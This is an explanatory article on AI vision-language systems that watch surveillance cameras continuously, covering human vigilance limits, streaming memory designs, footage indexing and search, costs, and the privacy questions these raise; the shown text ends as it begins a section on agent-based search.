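# Continuous AI video surveillance over multi-day streams: capability, privacy and oversight

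## What changes when a model watches a camera all day?

Continuous AI video surveillance uses artificial intelligence to analyse camera video that runs for hours, days or longer with no fixed end. Shops, schools, railways and police forces have kept cameras running for decades, but for most of that time hardly anyone looked at the footage. Newer systems use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. An operator types a description of a person, object or event in ordinary words, and the system searches last week's recordings or the live video for a match.

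### Cameras that only record

In the 1980s a convenience store's camera was a big, expensive device wired to a video recorder in the back room. Cameras have since become cheaper, sharper and far more common. A 2014 industry study estimated that the United States had around 40 million, or one for every 8.1 people. Yet Stanley (2019) argued in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that the social meaning of being on camera had barely changed. Customers assumed that the camera recorded them but that nobody would look at the recording unless something dramatic happened. They were mostly right, because analysing video took paid human hours and the vast majority of stored video was never watched. Stanley described people's movements as recorded but "practically obscure", a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court decision.

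People also paid poor attention during those hours. In *Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, a guide for the research arm of the US Justice Department, Green (1999) warned that most people's attention falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching monitors. A large urban high school of that period was about to spend $100,000 on exterior cameras to stop night-time vandalism. It dropped the plan when somebody asked who would watch more than 40 cameras, and anti-graffiti sealer, some fencing and glass block were cheaper.

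The 20-minute figure is best read as a rule of thumb. Laboratory work supports the general pattern that people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch, a finding that *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces back to experiments Mackworth published in 1948. A tired observer may become worse at telling targets from non-targets or merely more reluctant to report a target, and psychologists still have to separate these two causes. The size of the drop varies with the task. A review, *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cites a modest 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

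Fatigue may not be the main reason people miss events on camera. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) showed simulated security footage to 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitor cameras and 87 civilians who never had. Viewers had to describe anything suspicious aloud as they watched. During a staged drug deal and bicycle theft in an alley, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. Depending on the version, she either left a parcel on the ground or wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder. Afterwards, 66% of viewers failed to report her correctly (55% for the parcel, 79% for the pirate). Even when any mention of a background figure counted as a detection, 39% had missed her. Neither experience nor clip length (2 or 43 minutes) made a significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that viewers of the long clip may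 have lost focus during the empty stretch and regained it when the action began. Still, the result suggests that shorter shifts and better-trained guards would still leave many of these misses, because people absorbed in one event miss another in plain view.

This shortage of attention gave ordinary passers-by a good deal of privacy that no law guaranteed. It also let thefts and assaults happen in front of cameras unnoticed, and the two effects are hard to separate.

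### Software with a fixed list

Video analytics, the first software to take over some of the watching, was already an established business when Stanley's report appeared, with estimated worldwide sales of $3.2 billion in 2018. Vendors sold ready-made detectors. A virtual tripwire raised an alarm when somebody crossed a line drawn on the picture. Other detectors covered left luggage, loitering beyond a set time, movement in the wrong direction, a person lying motionless on the floor, or two people passing through a secure door on one card. Some products also searched recordings. BriefCam could overlay every pedestrian or vehicle from many hours of footage in a single short clip, which an operator could then filter for red cars or cyclists.

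Engineers had trained the network behind each detector on large numbers of labelled examples, and it could find only the categories they had labelled. To add a category, somebody had to collect and label new pictures. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an update to the 2019 report, noted that most commercial surveillance cameras now include some analytics of this sort. He also quoted an industry insider who said that vendors had marketed the older generation "way beyond real-life performance".

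### Models that accept any description

A VLM doesn't need the fixed list. Stanley gives the example of a zebra. A model that has never seen a photograph of one might still find it in a video, because its training text describes a zebra as something like a horse with stripes. However, vendors still use the older networks and sometimes combine them with VLMs.

A frame is one still picture from a video. An encoder network turns each frame into tokens, the units in which a model processes input, usually tens to hundreds per frame. The language model takes these tokens together with those of the operator's question and generates an answer. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model.

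Running the whole model again for every new question would be slow, so search systems usually prepare the footage in advance. They compute an embedding for each image or clip, a list of numbers that is similar for similar things. A phrase such as "red backpack" also gets an embedding, close to those of pictures that show one. The systems store the embeddings with captions, tags and times in an index, which a computer can search without replaying the video.

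*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) shows the simplest way to monitor surveillance footage with a vision-language model. The system sampled one frame per second from 950 videos covering 13 kinds of crime and accident, and asked the model a yes-or-no question about each frame, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" It shortlisted frames that got a confident "yes" for a human officer and logged the time, question and answer. The model had no extra training for any category, so an operator can look for arson instead of fighting by changing a word in the question.

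*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) includes prompts at both ends of this range. One gives the model 14 classes, from abuse to vandalism, and asks for the most likely, so the model is still limited to a fixed list, as older systems were. The other asks only for a description of the main action in 40 words or fewer. Newer work also removes the fixed viewpoint. In *Thinking with Cameras* (2026), a model called CamVLM receives a question and the current view, chooses how to move or zoom the camera, and repeats this with each new view until it can answer.

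*VESSI* reports a cut of more than 85% in review time. Cavasin and colleagues calculated this by comparing the computer's processing time with the footage's running time, so it excludes the time an officer then spends checking the shortlist. Their most reliable model, Qwen2.5-VL, processed an average of 156 minutes of video in about 23 minutes. On 5,909 hand-labelled frames, it flagged about 25% of those that showed the activity in question and wrongly flagged about 6% of those that did not. All four models tested were small, at roughly 7 billion parameters, and well behind the best of 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what the best models can do. But they show that software can process every second of a recording and still miss most of the relevant activity. Like the viewers in the pirate experiment, it can also miss things it was not asked to find, so a question about fighting will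 not turn up an abandoned parcel.

### The size of the job

One camera sampled once a second produces 86,400 frames a day, and a hundred cameras produce about 60.5 million a week. At 100 tokens per frame, which is towards the low end, that is about 6 billion tokens a week, far more than a model can process at once. The next section covers how systems handle this.

Software has made it affordable to watch every camera all day, which was never feasible with human viewers. A hundred cameras produce 16,800 hours of video a week, and giving each screen its own viewer would take 420 people working 40 hours each. In March 2025 Stanley estimated that a commercial model could analyse streamed video for roughly 10 cents per hour, or $1,680 a week for the hundred cameras. He also reported a calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that describing 68,000 personal photographs with Google's Gemini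 would cost $1.68. At that rate, describing one frame per second from every camera, or 60.5 million frames a week, would cost about $1,500. The two estimates rest on similar price lists, so their agreement proves little, and prices have changed since, but both put the cost of watching a camera around the clock at a few dollars a day.

That price covers a single pass over the footage, and open-ended watching can take many. At the speed Cavasin and colleagues measured, one copy of their system could keep up with six cameras while checking for one thing. Asking about all 13 of their categories separately would take almost five hours for every 156 minutes of video, so the system would fall further behind all day. Operators can combine questions in one prompt, buy more hardware or build an index first, and each choice affects what the system catches.

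Small error rates also add up. On 50 ordinary videos with no crime, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" for about 0.07% of frames. If a real street resembles those videos, that rate would produce around 60 false flags per camera per day for each question.

Stanley compared the shift from storing video to analysing it with water freezing, in which a small drop in temperature produces a different kind of substance. Events have supported the comparison on cost, but it is weaker on reliability. His 2025 update quotes a trade publication's test of one VLM product, which found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad".

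### Searching the past, watching the present, finding patterns

People use these systems in three ways, and the differences matter later for both accuracy and law.

Free-text search covers existing footage. After an incident, an investigator can type in a witness's description, such as a man in a purple shirt with a violin case (Stanley's example), and get back a list of times and cameras. The search reaches back only as far as the operator has kept the footage or the index. Most of the people in that footage have nothing to do with the case.

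A standing alert is a description that the system checks against live video until something matches. Stanley's examples range from a text message when the dog jumps on the couch to a warning whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood, and the same text box accepts both requests. He adds a request to report anyone "behaving suspiciously", which is troubling for a different reason, because the operator names no behaviour and leaves the model to decide what counts. An alert can work without an archive, so a rule that limits only storage would not restrict it.

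Pattern search looks for repeated movements or companions over many days, with no named suspect. An operator might ask which cars stopped outside a warehouse on at least four nights this month. The system has to link sightings of the same car or person across days, and every car that passed is a candidate until the search rules it out. When Stanley wrote in 2019, military and academic researchers were already working on a related technique called "pattern of life" analysis, which learns a person's routine to predict where they will be or to raise an alarm when the routine changes. More recently, a post on the ACLU's *Free Future* blog objected that Flock, a company best known for license plate readers, uses AI to report "suspicious" movement patterns to police.

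AI that watches cameras continuously could be useful in many ways. Even in his first report, which argued for banning mass surveillance by video analytics, Stanley counted automated lifeguards at swimming pools and better environmental monitoring among the benefits. He worries that a system that works badly will lead to false accusations, especially if it works just well enough that people stop checking it, and that a system that works well will let its owner record and judge far more of what people do. We therefore need to know first what these systems can do over days of real footage, as opposed to short clips and sales demonstrations, and then what they expose about the people who walk past, nearly all of whom no one has any reason to look for. Somebody also has to decide who may use them, for which searches and alerts, and under what limits.

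## How can a model process video that never ends?

A vision-language model answers a question about a video using the tokens of every frame in its input. A computer can hold all the tokens from a short clip in memory, but a camera that never stops adds more every second. The system therefore has to keep discarding or compressing earlier tokens even before anyone has asked a question.

### Why a whole day does not fit

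For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to find and draw on earlier ones. The model stores them in a key-value cache, because computing them afresh for each new token would be far too slow. The size of the cache is:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the key and the value. Heads are units within a layer that each keep their own keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value list.

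An open model with about 8 billion parameters might have 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and store each number in 2 bytes. Caching one token's keys and values then takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB. At 256 tokens a frame and one frame a second, a day of video produces about 22 million tokens and 3.3 terabytes of cache. The cache would fill a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory in 35 minutes, even if the model took up no room. *StreamFlow* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a cache of 1,288 MiB for 9,161 tokens, which is also 144 KiB a token.

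Some newer models need less memory per token. *Dreamcatcher* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 27 billion parameters in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing cache, while the other 48 keep a state of fixed size. The cache takes up 64 KiB per token, so a day of video would still fill about 1.4 terabytes.

Disks of that size are cheap, so storage is only part of the problem. An ordinary model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the footage roughly quadruples the computation. Models also get worse on inputs longer than those they were trained on, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *StreamingVLM* that existing models pass that length after two to five minutes of video.

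The model therefore has to discard some information, and nobody can know in advance what will matter. *StreamScout* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method of compressing video as it arrives can guarantee keeping the information needed to answer a later question. Every method below relies on a guess about future questions, and each fails on different ones.

### Ways to keep less

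The simplest way to reduce computation is to process fewer frames. A system that samples one frame a second from a camera recording 25 skips 96% of the frames and misses anything that starts and finishes between two samples, such as a hand slipping into a bag.

Motion filters go further and drop the parts of each frame that have not changed. StreamFlow does this on the raw pixels, before the compute-heavy encoder runs. It takes frames in groups of four, keeps the first one whole, and keeps from each of the other three only the half of the image patches that differ most from the first. When Fu and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing half the patches, their filter preserved 61% of the local movement in the test videos, against 50% for the best alternative. Accuracy on questions about the current scene was only 1.4 percentage points lower than with every patch kept. But the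 filter always drops the same number of patches, so an empty corridor takes as much computing as a crowded one. A filter that skipped unchanged frames altogether would save far more computing on a fixed camera, but it could miss slow or faint changes such as thickening smoke.

A sliding window keeps the last few seconds or minutes of video and deletes everything older, so its memory use never grows. It does surprisingly well in tests. In *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary VLM only the last four frames, taken one second apart. It scored 65.1% on OVO-Bench, which asks questions at particular moments in a running video, compared with about 93% for people. HERMES, the best published streaming system in the comparison, scored 59.2% with the same underlying model and an elaborate memory.

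That success comes partly from the mix of questions. Six of the nine question types in the comparison concern the present scene, and Shen and colleagues argue that one of the other three measures resistance to misleading questions more than memory. *What Should a Streaming Video Model Remember?* (2026) notes that evidence cannot be recovered once it has left the window.

A gentler approach is to compress old video in stages. *FluxMem* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the latest eight frames in full in a short-term memory. When a frame leaves this memory, the system drops each token that closely resembles its surroundings in both the previous and the next frame. The remaining tokens enter a mid-term memory covering 64 frames. When tokens leave the mid-term memory, the system groups similar neighbouring ones and stores each group's average in a long-term memory. Once the long-term memory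 is full, the system deletes its oldest entries.

Dropping about 64% of the tokens in this way raised accuracy on one long-video test from 67.9% to 73.1%, presumably because many of them were repetitive and hindered the model. On OVO-Bench it also cut the delay after image encoding by 70%. However, the method loses fine detail. An average of several patches may still show that somebody stood at the gate but not what was written on the person's badge. The "long-term" memory also reached back only a little over four minutes in Xie and colleagues' streaming tests, which allowed at most 256 frames at one frame a second. *Beyond Retrieval* (Qu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a related design that sorts tokens leaving the short-term memory into those to drop, compress or preserve, but it also works within a fixed budget.

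Text takes up far less space than images. StreamScout writes one timestamped caption for every 16 seconds of video and keeps at most 64 frames. When a user asks a question, the model reads the captions and the four latest frames, then either answers or retrieves more frames. It can first retrieve up to eight older frames about 32 seconds apart, then 12 chosen for their similarity to the question. Easy questions therefore need less computation. After additional training, one version answered in about a second on average and used 59% fewer tokens than a model given evenly spaced frames.

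After a day of video, StreamScout would depend almost entirely on its captions for a record of what happened. It makes room by deleting frames where they are closest together in time, so after 24 hours its 64 frames would be about 22 minutes apart. Someone who crossed the view in 20 seconds would have roughly a one in 70 chance of appearing in a saved frame. Otherwise, the only record of that person would be a caption, if one mentioned them, and "people walk past the shop" would not help an investigator looking for a green jacket. The captions also accumulate at 5,400 a day. If each took 50 tokens, they would add 270,000 tokens a day, and the timeline would soon be too long for the model to process.

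The remaining option is to keep a large store outside the model and fetch only the clips that seem relevant. ReKV, an earlier system that Shen and colleagues describe, saves the key-value cache to disk and loads the matching parts when somebody asks a question. This option loses the least information, but it needs the most storage and depends on the search finding the right moment. It can also make the model worse at interpreting the current scene. When Shen and colleagues added five retrieved clips to the most recent frames, accuracy on questions about past events rose by 7.1 points, but accuracy in the current scene fell by 9.2 points for recognizing objects and 8.1 for reading text. Overall accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 63.7%. They hypothesize that the retrieved clips draw the model's attention away from the present.

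### StreamingVLM and two hours of sport

StreamingVLM combines a sliding window with a little text, and shows how far a small, fixed memory can go. Xu and colleagues built it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to give live commentary on sports matches. Its cache holds three things:

- 512 tokens from the very beginning, consisting of the instructions and the earliest text. These are the "attention sinks". Language models direct a good deal of attention to the first tokens they receive, almost regardless of content, and become unstable if a system deletes them.
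- The vision tokens of the last 16 seconds, enough to follow an action in progress.
- The last 512 tokens of text, mostly the model's own commentary.

As new frames come in, the system deletes the oldest vision tokens and reuses the stored keys and values of the remaining tokens. An ordinary overlapping window recomputes these keys and values each time it moves, which is too slow for live use.

Every token has a number that marks its place in the sequence. Deleting old tokens leaves gaps in this numbering, and over a long match the numbers would exceed any seen in training. StreamingVLM therefore renumbers the tokens it keeps, so that their numbers are consecutive and stay within a fixed range. Without this step, the win rate of its commentary in the comparison described below fell from 66% to 25%.

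Xu and colleagues had to prepare the model for this kind of memory without training it on hours of video at a time. They cut matches into 24-second chunks, each overlapping the next by 12 seconds, and let the model attend to everything within a chunk. They placed each second's frames next to its words and used "..." for seconds in which the commentator said nothing, so the model also learned when to produce no commentary. Each chunk included some of the earlier commentary, cut to the same lengths as in live use. Training took about 128 days of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

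The StreamingVLM test used 20 full matches averaging 2.12 hours each. GPT-5 compared StreamingVLM's commentary with that of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using the human commentary as a reference. StreamingVLM won 66.18% of the comparisons, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-4o mini could not run continuously and instead received the match in 100-second chunks, together with the earlier text. StreamingVLM kept up with video at up to 8 frames a second on one H100, and its quality held steady from the first fifth of the match to the last.

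The results also suggest that good commentary requires little visual memory. With one second of past video in the cache, the win rate was 63.5%. Keeping 16 seconds added less than three percentage points, and 32 seconds was slightly worse than 16. In a separate trial on basketball, a version that kept all its earlier text did worse than one that deleted most of it (60.4% against 73.6%).

At the test's minimum of two words a second, 512 tokens of text cover about three minutes. If a spectator runs onto the pitch in the tenth minute, StreamingVLM can describe it at the time, but by the fifteenth minute it probably retains no trace of the event. A sports match is also an easy case in one respect, because something is nearly always happening. The experiments do not include quieter footage, such as a car park where an hour passes between events.

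### Different guesses about what will matter

Designs with a longer memory need a rule for what to keep when space runs short. StreamFlow's long-term memory has 96 slots, each holding a group of four frames, most of them already thinned by the motion filter. When all the slots are full, StreamFlow merges the two neighbouring groups whose first frames look most alike. A busy minute can therefore take up as many slots as a quiet hour. If the model pays too little attention to the images as it writes an answer, the system searches this memory, compresses the four best-matching groups into 32 tokens and inserts them.

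Removing the long-term memory lowered StreamFlow's score by only 1.4 points on questions about the current scene, but by 10.4 points on the longest videos in another test. The memory has a fixed size, however, so each slot must cover more time as the video gets longer. If a day of video is divided among 96 slots, each slot covers 15 minutes with four frames. After a month, the average slot would cover seven and a half hours. Merging tends to erase events such as a brief visit to a doorway that otherwise looks the same all day, because the frames before and after the visit are so alike.

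Dreamcatcher instead keeps surprising footage. It runs a second model, V-JEPA 2, which has learned from other video how scenes usually develop and predicts the next two seconds from the previous 14. The system compares this prediction with what the camera shows and treats large errors as surprising. A simple motion filter would store far more footage of someone chopping vegetables than is useful, because chopping changes many pixels even though it is predictable.

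Recent video stays complete, and the share of tokens kept from older video falls quickly towards a floor:

share kept = 0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−age in seconds / 20)

After a minute this is about 33%, and it never falls below 30%. Half of the remaining space goes to the most surprising tokens and half to a varied sample of everything else, in case a later question concerns something ordinary. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves up to 12 stored segments by similarity and has the VLM judge whether each adds anything to the current view. It uses at most four of them for the final answer.

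He and colleagues tested surprise against simpler rules with the same amount of storage. With an 8-billion-parameter model, surprise scored 76.4% on OVO-Bench, simple differences between frames scored 72.0%, and a varied sample alone scored 68.4%. With the 27-billion-parameter model, surprise's lead over frame differences shrank from 4.4 points to 1.8, so the choice of rule may matter less with a better model. Long memory helped in a separate test, which used questions about events that had ended more than a minute earlier. With the larger model, Dreamcatcher scored 70.3%, FluxMem 54.8%, and the four-frame window, which keeps nothing from that far back, 31.0%.

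V-JEPA 2 processes only the central square of a wide picture, so a door at the edge of a fixed camera's frame gets no surprise score and is covered only by the general sample. Each answer can draw on at most four stored segments of up to 16 seconds each, or about a minute of past video. That may be enough to find where someone left a bag, but it is a poor basis for a pattern search, such as counting how often a van came by this week.

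*What Should a Streaming Video Model Remember?* describes a third rule, which protects memory entries that were surprising, recently updated or often consulted. In a surveillance system, protecting often-consulted entries would make the memory depend partly on its operators, since it would be more likely to keep entries about people and places they had asked about before.

### Running without end is not remembering without end

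Papers in this field often describe their systems as handling infinite or unbounded video. This can mean that a system can run indefinitely, with memory use and delay that stay constant however long the camera has been on. StreamingVLM and the four-frame window both do this by discarding older information. It can also mean that a system can answer questions about any earlier moment, which no fixed-size memory can do for a stream that keeps growing. Such a memory has to either delete older information, as FluxMem does, or store the past in less and less detail, as StreamFlow does.

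Dreamcatcher comes closer because it lets its store grow. The amount the model reads for each question stays roughly constant, but the store gains about 14 MiB a minute, or 20 GiB a day. A hundred cameras would produce about 63 terabytes in a month. At around 2 megabits a second for each camera, the store takes up about as much space as an ordinary compressed recording of the same video. The system would also have to choose its 12 candidates from some 11,000 segments for each day of footage, and the published tests do not show how well that works. Most of the evidence here comes from videos lasting minutes, and some from videos lasting a few hours. Accuracy tests should therefore also measure recall over longer periods.

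How much this matters depends on the use. An alert for a fight or a fall needs only the last few seconds of video, so a system with almost no memory can run it indefinitely. Keeping no footage is better for privacy, although the system still examines everyone who passes. Free-text search and pattern search need earlier footage, so the practical approach is usually to keep the recording and index it, so that the model can return to the original images when necessary.

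He and colleagues acknowledge that a memory which lets a latecomer to a workshop ask which tool the instructor used would also let someone ask about a bystander who briefly came into view. They recommend visible notice of recording, limits on who may query the history, and control over when it is deleted. The software enforces none of these by itself, and because it selects what to store before anyone asks a question, it cannot leave out people who later prove irrelevant.

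### What a camera-day costs

Published processing speeds give a rough idea of the computing needed to keep up with one camera for 24 hours. The figures below cover processing the video as it arrives, not answering questions about it afterwards.

| System | Measured by | What it produces | Hardware | GPU-hours per camera-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingVLM | Xu and colleagues | Running commentary | One H100 | About 3 |
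| Dreamcatcher | He and colleagues | Stored visual tokens | Two RTX 6000 Ada | About 6.6 |
| StreamScout | Zhang and colleagues | A caption every 16 seconds and up to 64 frames | One A100 | About 7 |

The StreamScout figure comes from its reported 17.6 seconds of GPU time per minute of video. Dreamcatcher needs 274 milliseconds on two GPUs for every two seconds of video. The StreamingVLM figure is more optimistic because it is based on the assumption that a GPU able to follow one match at 8 frames a second could follow eight cameras at one frame a second. Eight cameras would need eight separate caches and eight streams of text, so the true figure is probably higher, unless the system generates much less text than sports commentary requires.

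If a GPU rents for an illustrative $2 an hour, these figures come to between $6 and $14 a day for each camera. Stanley's estimate for a commercial model, 10 cents an hour, comes to $2.40 a day. StreamingVLM would match that only if an H100 rented for 80 cents an hour. The gap is not very surprising, because the research systems ran on older or smaller hardware than a large provider would use and mostly handled one stream at a time, whereas a commercial service can process many customers' requests together. The estimates also cover different outputs, from a stream of commentary to a searchable memory, so the evidence supports only a rough range of a few dollars to the low teens per camera per day.

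A hundred cameras would need between 13 and 30 GPUs running all day, based on the range in the table. That is affordable for a city or a large retailer but a serious expense for a single school. A motion filter could reduce the cost considerably. If a loading dock is active for only a tenth of the day and the system runs the large model only then, the cost falls by about nine tenths, but the system is also less likely to notice anything the filter ignores.

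Nearly all the money is spent on preparing the footage for questions, though nobody will ever ask about most of it. Dreamcatcher takes about 3.2 seconds to answer a question, so asking the same one of a hundred cameras would occupy its two GPUs for a little over five minutes.

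## How does footage become a searchable record of events?

Suppose a man walks up to the north gate of a railway station at 14:32, puts a bag down by the wall and walks off 40 seconds later. Nobody is watching the camera feed. An investigator can find him the next day by typing a description only if software has already turned those 40 seconds into entries in an index. What the software records then largely determines which questions the investigator can answer later.

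### From video to index

A small network called a detector finds the people and vehicles in each frame and draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each. A tracker then joins the boxes from successive frames into a track, so the system treats the man as one person while he stays in view. If he disappears behind a pillar for too long, he usually gets a new track when he comes out. Linking him to his appearances on other cameras is harder, and the next section covers it.

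*ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for surveillance video, built at the chipmaker Qualcomm, that uses these tracks to decide what to index. The system drops footage with nobody in it, cuts the rest into one clip per track and crops each clip to the person's box. An encoder turns each cropped clip into a single embedding, which the system stores with the camera's ID, the time and the coordinates of the box. The encoder receives the same number of tokens however long the clip is, so if a man waits at the gate for ten minutes, a brief moment with a bag may barely affect his embedding.

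Cropping images to show individual people makes a particular person easier to find but removes the surroundings. Park and colleagues compared indexing whole frames with indexing cropped people, using 1,041 multiple-choice questions about surveillance videos. Overall accuracy was 66.6% with whole frames and 66.0% with crops. For questions that involved finding a person shown in a photograph, crops did better, at 60.5% against 57.5%. These gaps are small, and a system can keep both kinds of entry. NVIDIA's video-search product, described in its guide *Search Workflow*, has one index for actions in clips and another for the appearance of each tracked object.

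A vision-language model can also describe the footage in words. *Empowering Agentic Video Analytics Systems with Video Language Models* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes AVAS, a system built at Microsoft Research. AVAS cuts the stream into three-second pieces and has a small model caption each one, which produces 28,800 captions a day. It then merges neighbouring pieces with similar captions into events and writes a summary of each, so the scene at the gate might become three events: a man arrives, puts down a bag and leaves. On a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, AVAS indexed 4.4 frames a second. The stream was sampled at two frames a second, so AVAS could keep up with live video.

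The entries often go into separate databases. *Integrated Semantic and Temporal Alignment for Interactive Video Retrieval* (2025) describes a design with three: one for embeddings, one for text visible in the frame, and one for file names and times. All three use the same ID for each selected frame, so a match in any of them leads back to that frame.

Some products save space by indexing less. NVIDIA's software has an optional filter that skips a new embedding if it closely resembles several recent ones in a row, and the skipped moments do not appear in search results. Plumerai, which sells search software for home cameras, uses face, object and motion detection to choose which frames and regions to index, and can do this on the camera.

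### From a sentence to a clip

The investigator types "person leaving a bag by the north gate". A text encoder turns this sentence into an embedding with as many numbers as those of the clips. Engineers train the text and image encoders together on large collections of captioned pictures, so that their embeddings are comparable. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

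cos(q, v) = (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + qₙvₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖v‖)

Here q is the query's embedding, v is a clip's, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². The result ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values for embeddings that point in more similar directions. With three numbers instead of hundreds, a query of (1, 2, 2) and a clip of (2, 1, 2) give (2 + 2 + 4) / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A clip of (2, −2, 1) gives (2 − 4 + 2) / 9, or 0. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, so they only need to calculate the numerator.

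Scores between a sentence and real video tend to be far lower than 0.89. NVIDIA's guide uses 0.2 as an example of a minimum score, though the best value depends on the footage. The score ranks clips and is not a probability, so 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that the man left a bag. A search that returns the ten closest clips will return ten even if the event never happened. A minimum score can prevent this, but it risks hiding a real match that was dark or partly blocked.

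Comparing a query with every embedding is slow in a large archive. A hundred cameras that each produce one embedding a second generate 259 million embeddings in 30 days, or about 400 gigabytes at 768 numbers each. Databases therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. *KEPT* (2025), a system for driving video, first groups similar embeddings into clusters, then links each embedding to some of its near neighbours in the same cluster. A search follows these links to embeddings closer and closer to the query, so it checks only a small share of the archive, but it can occasionally miss the best match.

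Filtering by time and place cuts the work much further. One camera produces 14,400 embeddings in four hours, few enough for an ordinary computer to compare them all with the query almost instantly. The filters also supply facts missing from the image, such as which gate is the north one, which the system has to get from the camera's name. In NVIDIA's product, the chat assistant uses a language model to pick out camera names, times, actions and clothing from a request. The plain search box does not do this, so adding "by the north gate" to a search has little effect unless the user also selects the right camera.

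When a request mentions both an action and an appearance, such as a person in a green jacket carrying boxes, NVIDIA's assistant first finds clips of the action and then reorders them with this default formula:

score = 1 / (action rank + 60) + 0.5 × appearance score

The first part cannot exceed about 0.017. If the appearance score runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.04 in how well the jacket matches outweighs the entire ranking by action. The system therefore uses the action to shortlist clips but orders them largely by the jacket.

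A larger model can then re-check the best results and move the right clip up the list, but it cannot find a clip that the first search missed. The benefit therefore depends on how often the right clip is on the shortlist but not at the top. In *Search over the Visual World* (2026), the company VideoDB reports a test of its own product with more than 9,800 searches of public video collections. The product ranked the right clip first in 73% of searches, in the top ten in 91% and in the top 50 in 96%.

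Designs differ in how many results they re-check. *Decoupling Semantics and Logic* (2026) fetches 1,000 candidates, then re-checks them using speech and on-screen text, which it leaves out of the first search because they made the embeddings noisier. *ViLL-E* (2026) asks a video model whether each of the top 20 results matches the description, then ranks them by the model's score for "yes" relative to "no". This raised the share of searches that put the right video first by about 2%.

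NVIDIA's checker splits the query into conditions, such as "person" and "carrying boxes", and confirms a clip only if it meets all of them. By default it examines the top five of ten results. The user still sees all ten, with the rejected clips marked. The checker also partly makes up for the fact that embeddings capture "without" poorly. According to NVIDIA's list of known faults, a search for people without a yellow hat may return the same clips as a search for people with one.

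As a last check, a person watches the clip. This matters for the bag, because a still of a man bending over it looks much the same whether he is leaving it or picking it up. The reviewer also needs to see what came before and after. In Park and colleagues' tests, the time interval the system returned and the correct one overlapped on average for only 13.6% of the total time they covered together, so the clip may start too late or stop too early.

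### Embeddings, captions and graphs

A third kind of record, a graph, stores people, objects and events as separate entries with links between them. Rege, Sadhu and colleagues built EGAgent at Meta for wearable cameras (*Agentic Very Long Video Understanding*, 2026). It stores each link as a database row with the source entry, the relation, the target entry, the start and end times, and the supporting text. The graph in AVAS also records which event came before which. *GESTO* (2026) groups short interactions under larger activities and ties them to objects and places, so a user can start from an object and find what people did with it.

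The differences are easiest to see with questions about the station:

| Question | Embeddings | Captions | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was there a green suitcase at the gate? | Good, even if nobody thought of suitcases beforehand | Only if a caption mentioned it and its colour | Only if the suitcase has an entry |
| What did the man do after he put the bag down? | Poor, because the next scene need not resemble the question | Good, by reading on | Good, by following the links |
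| How often did the white van stop here this week? | Finds similar pictures but does not count visits | Possible, if the captions describe the van consistently | Good, if the system linked every visit to one van |
| What happened overnight? | Poor, because there is nothing specific to match | Good | Good |

Model-written captions lose a great deal of what a video shows. When Park and colleagues replaced the video in their tests with captions from the same model that answered the questions, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 52.3%. With captions by human annotators it rose to 83.2%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had generated the questions from those captions. The experiment still suggests that the main weakness is what the model leaves out. Better models should narrow the gap, but they cannot close it entirely because every caption omits some detail.

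The evidence for using graphs comes from questions about relationships. Rege and colleagues tested a system on 500 multiple-choice questions about a week in one person's life, recorded in about 50 hours of video from camera glasses. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, adding the graph to frame and transcript search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 50.7%, or about ten more correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.6% on questions about relationships but fell from 48.0% to 44.0% on questions about individual items. The system also had transcripts in which people had labelled each speaker by hand, whereas a station camera would have no such transcripts and often no sound.

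Building a graph also introduces errors. EGAgent extracts its links from captions and transcripts, so anything they omit is missing from the graph. Like older video analytics, it uses a fixed list, with only four relations (talks to, interacts with, mentions and uses). The man leaving his bag behind would probably be recorded only as "interacts with". AVAS groups entries with similar descriptions to identify those that concern the same thing. This correctly unites "raccoon" with its Latin name, *Procyon lotor*, but it could also merge two men in dark jackets into one.

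*Search over the Visual World* argues that no single embedding can capture counts, visible text, identities and events all at once, and recommends several indexes on a shared timeline. VideoDB has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells such a system, but the results above also support it. AVAS already searches events, people and objects, and frame embeddings together, then adds up the scores for each event.

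### Questions that take several searches

No single clip matches a question like "Where did the man with the bag come from, and did anyone pick it up?" A language-model agent can handle such a question by choosing a search, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an agent only if it keeps track of its evidence and uses that evidence to choose at least one further step, such as where to look or when to stop.

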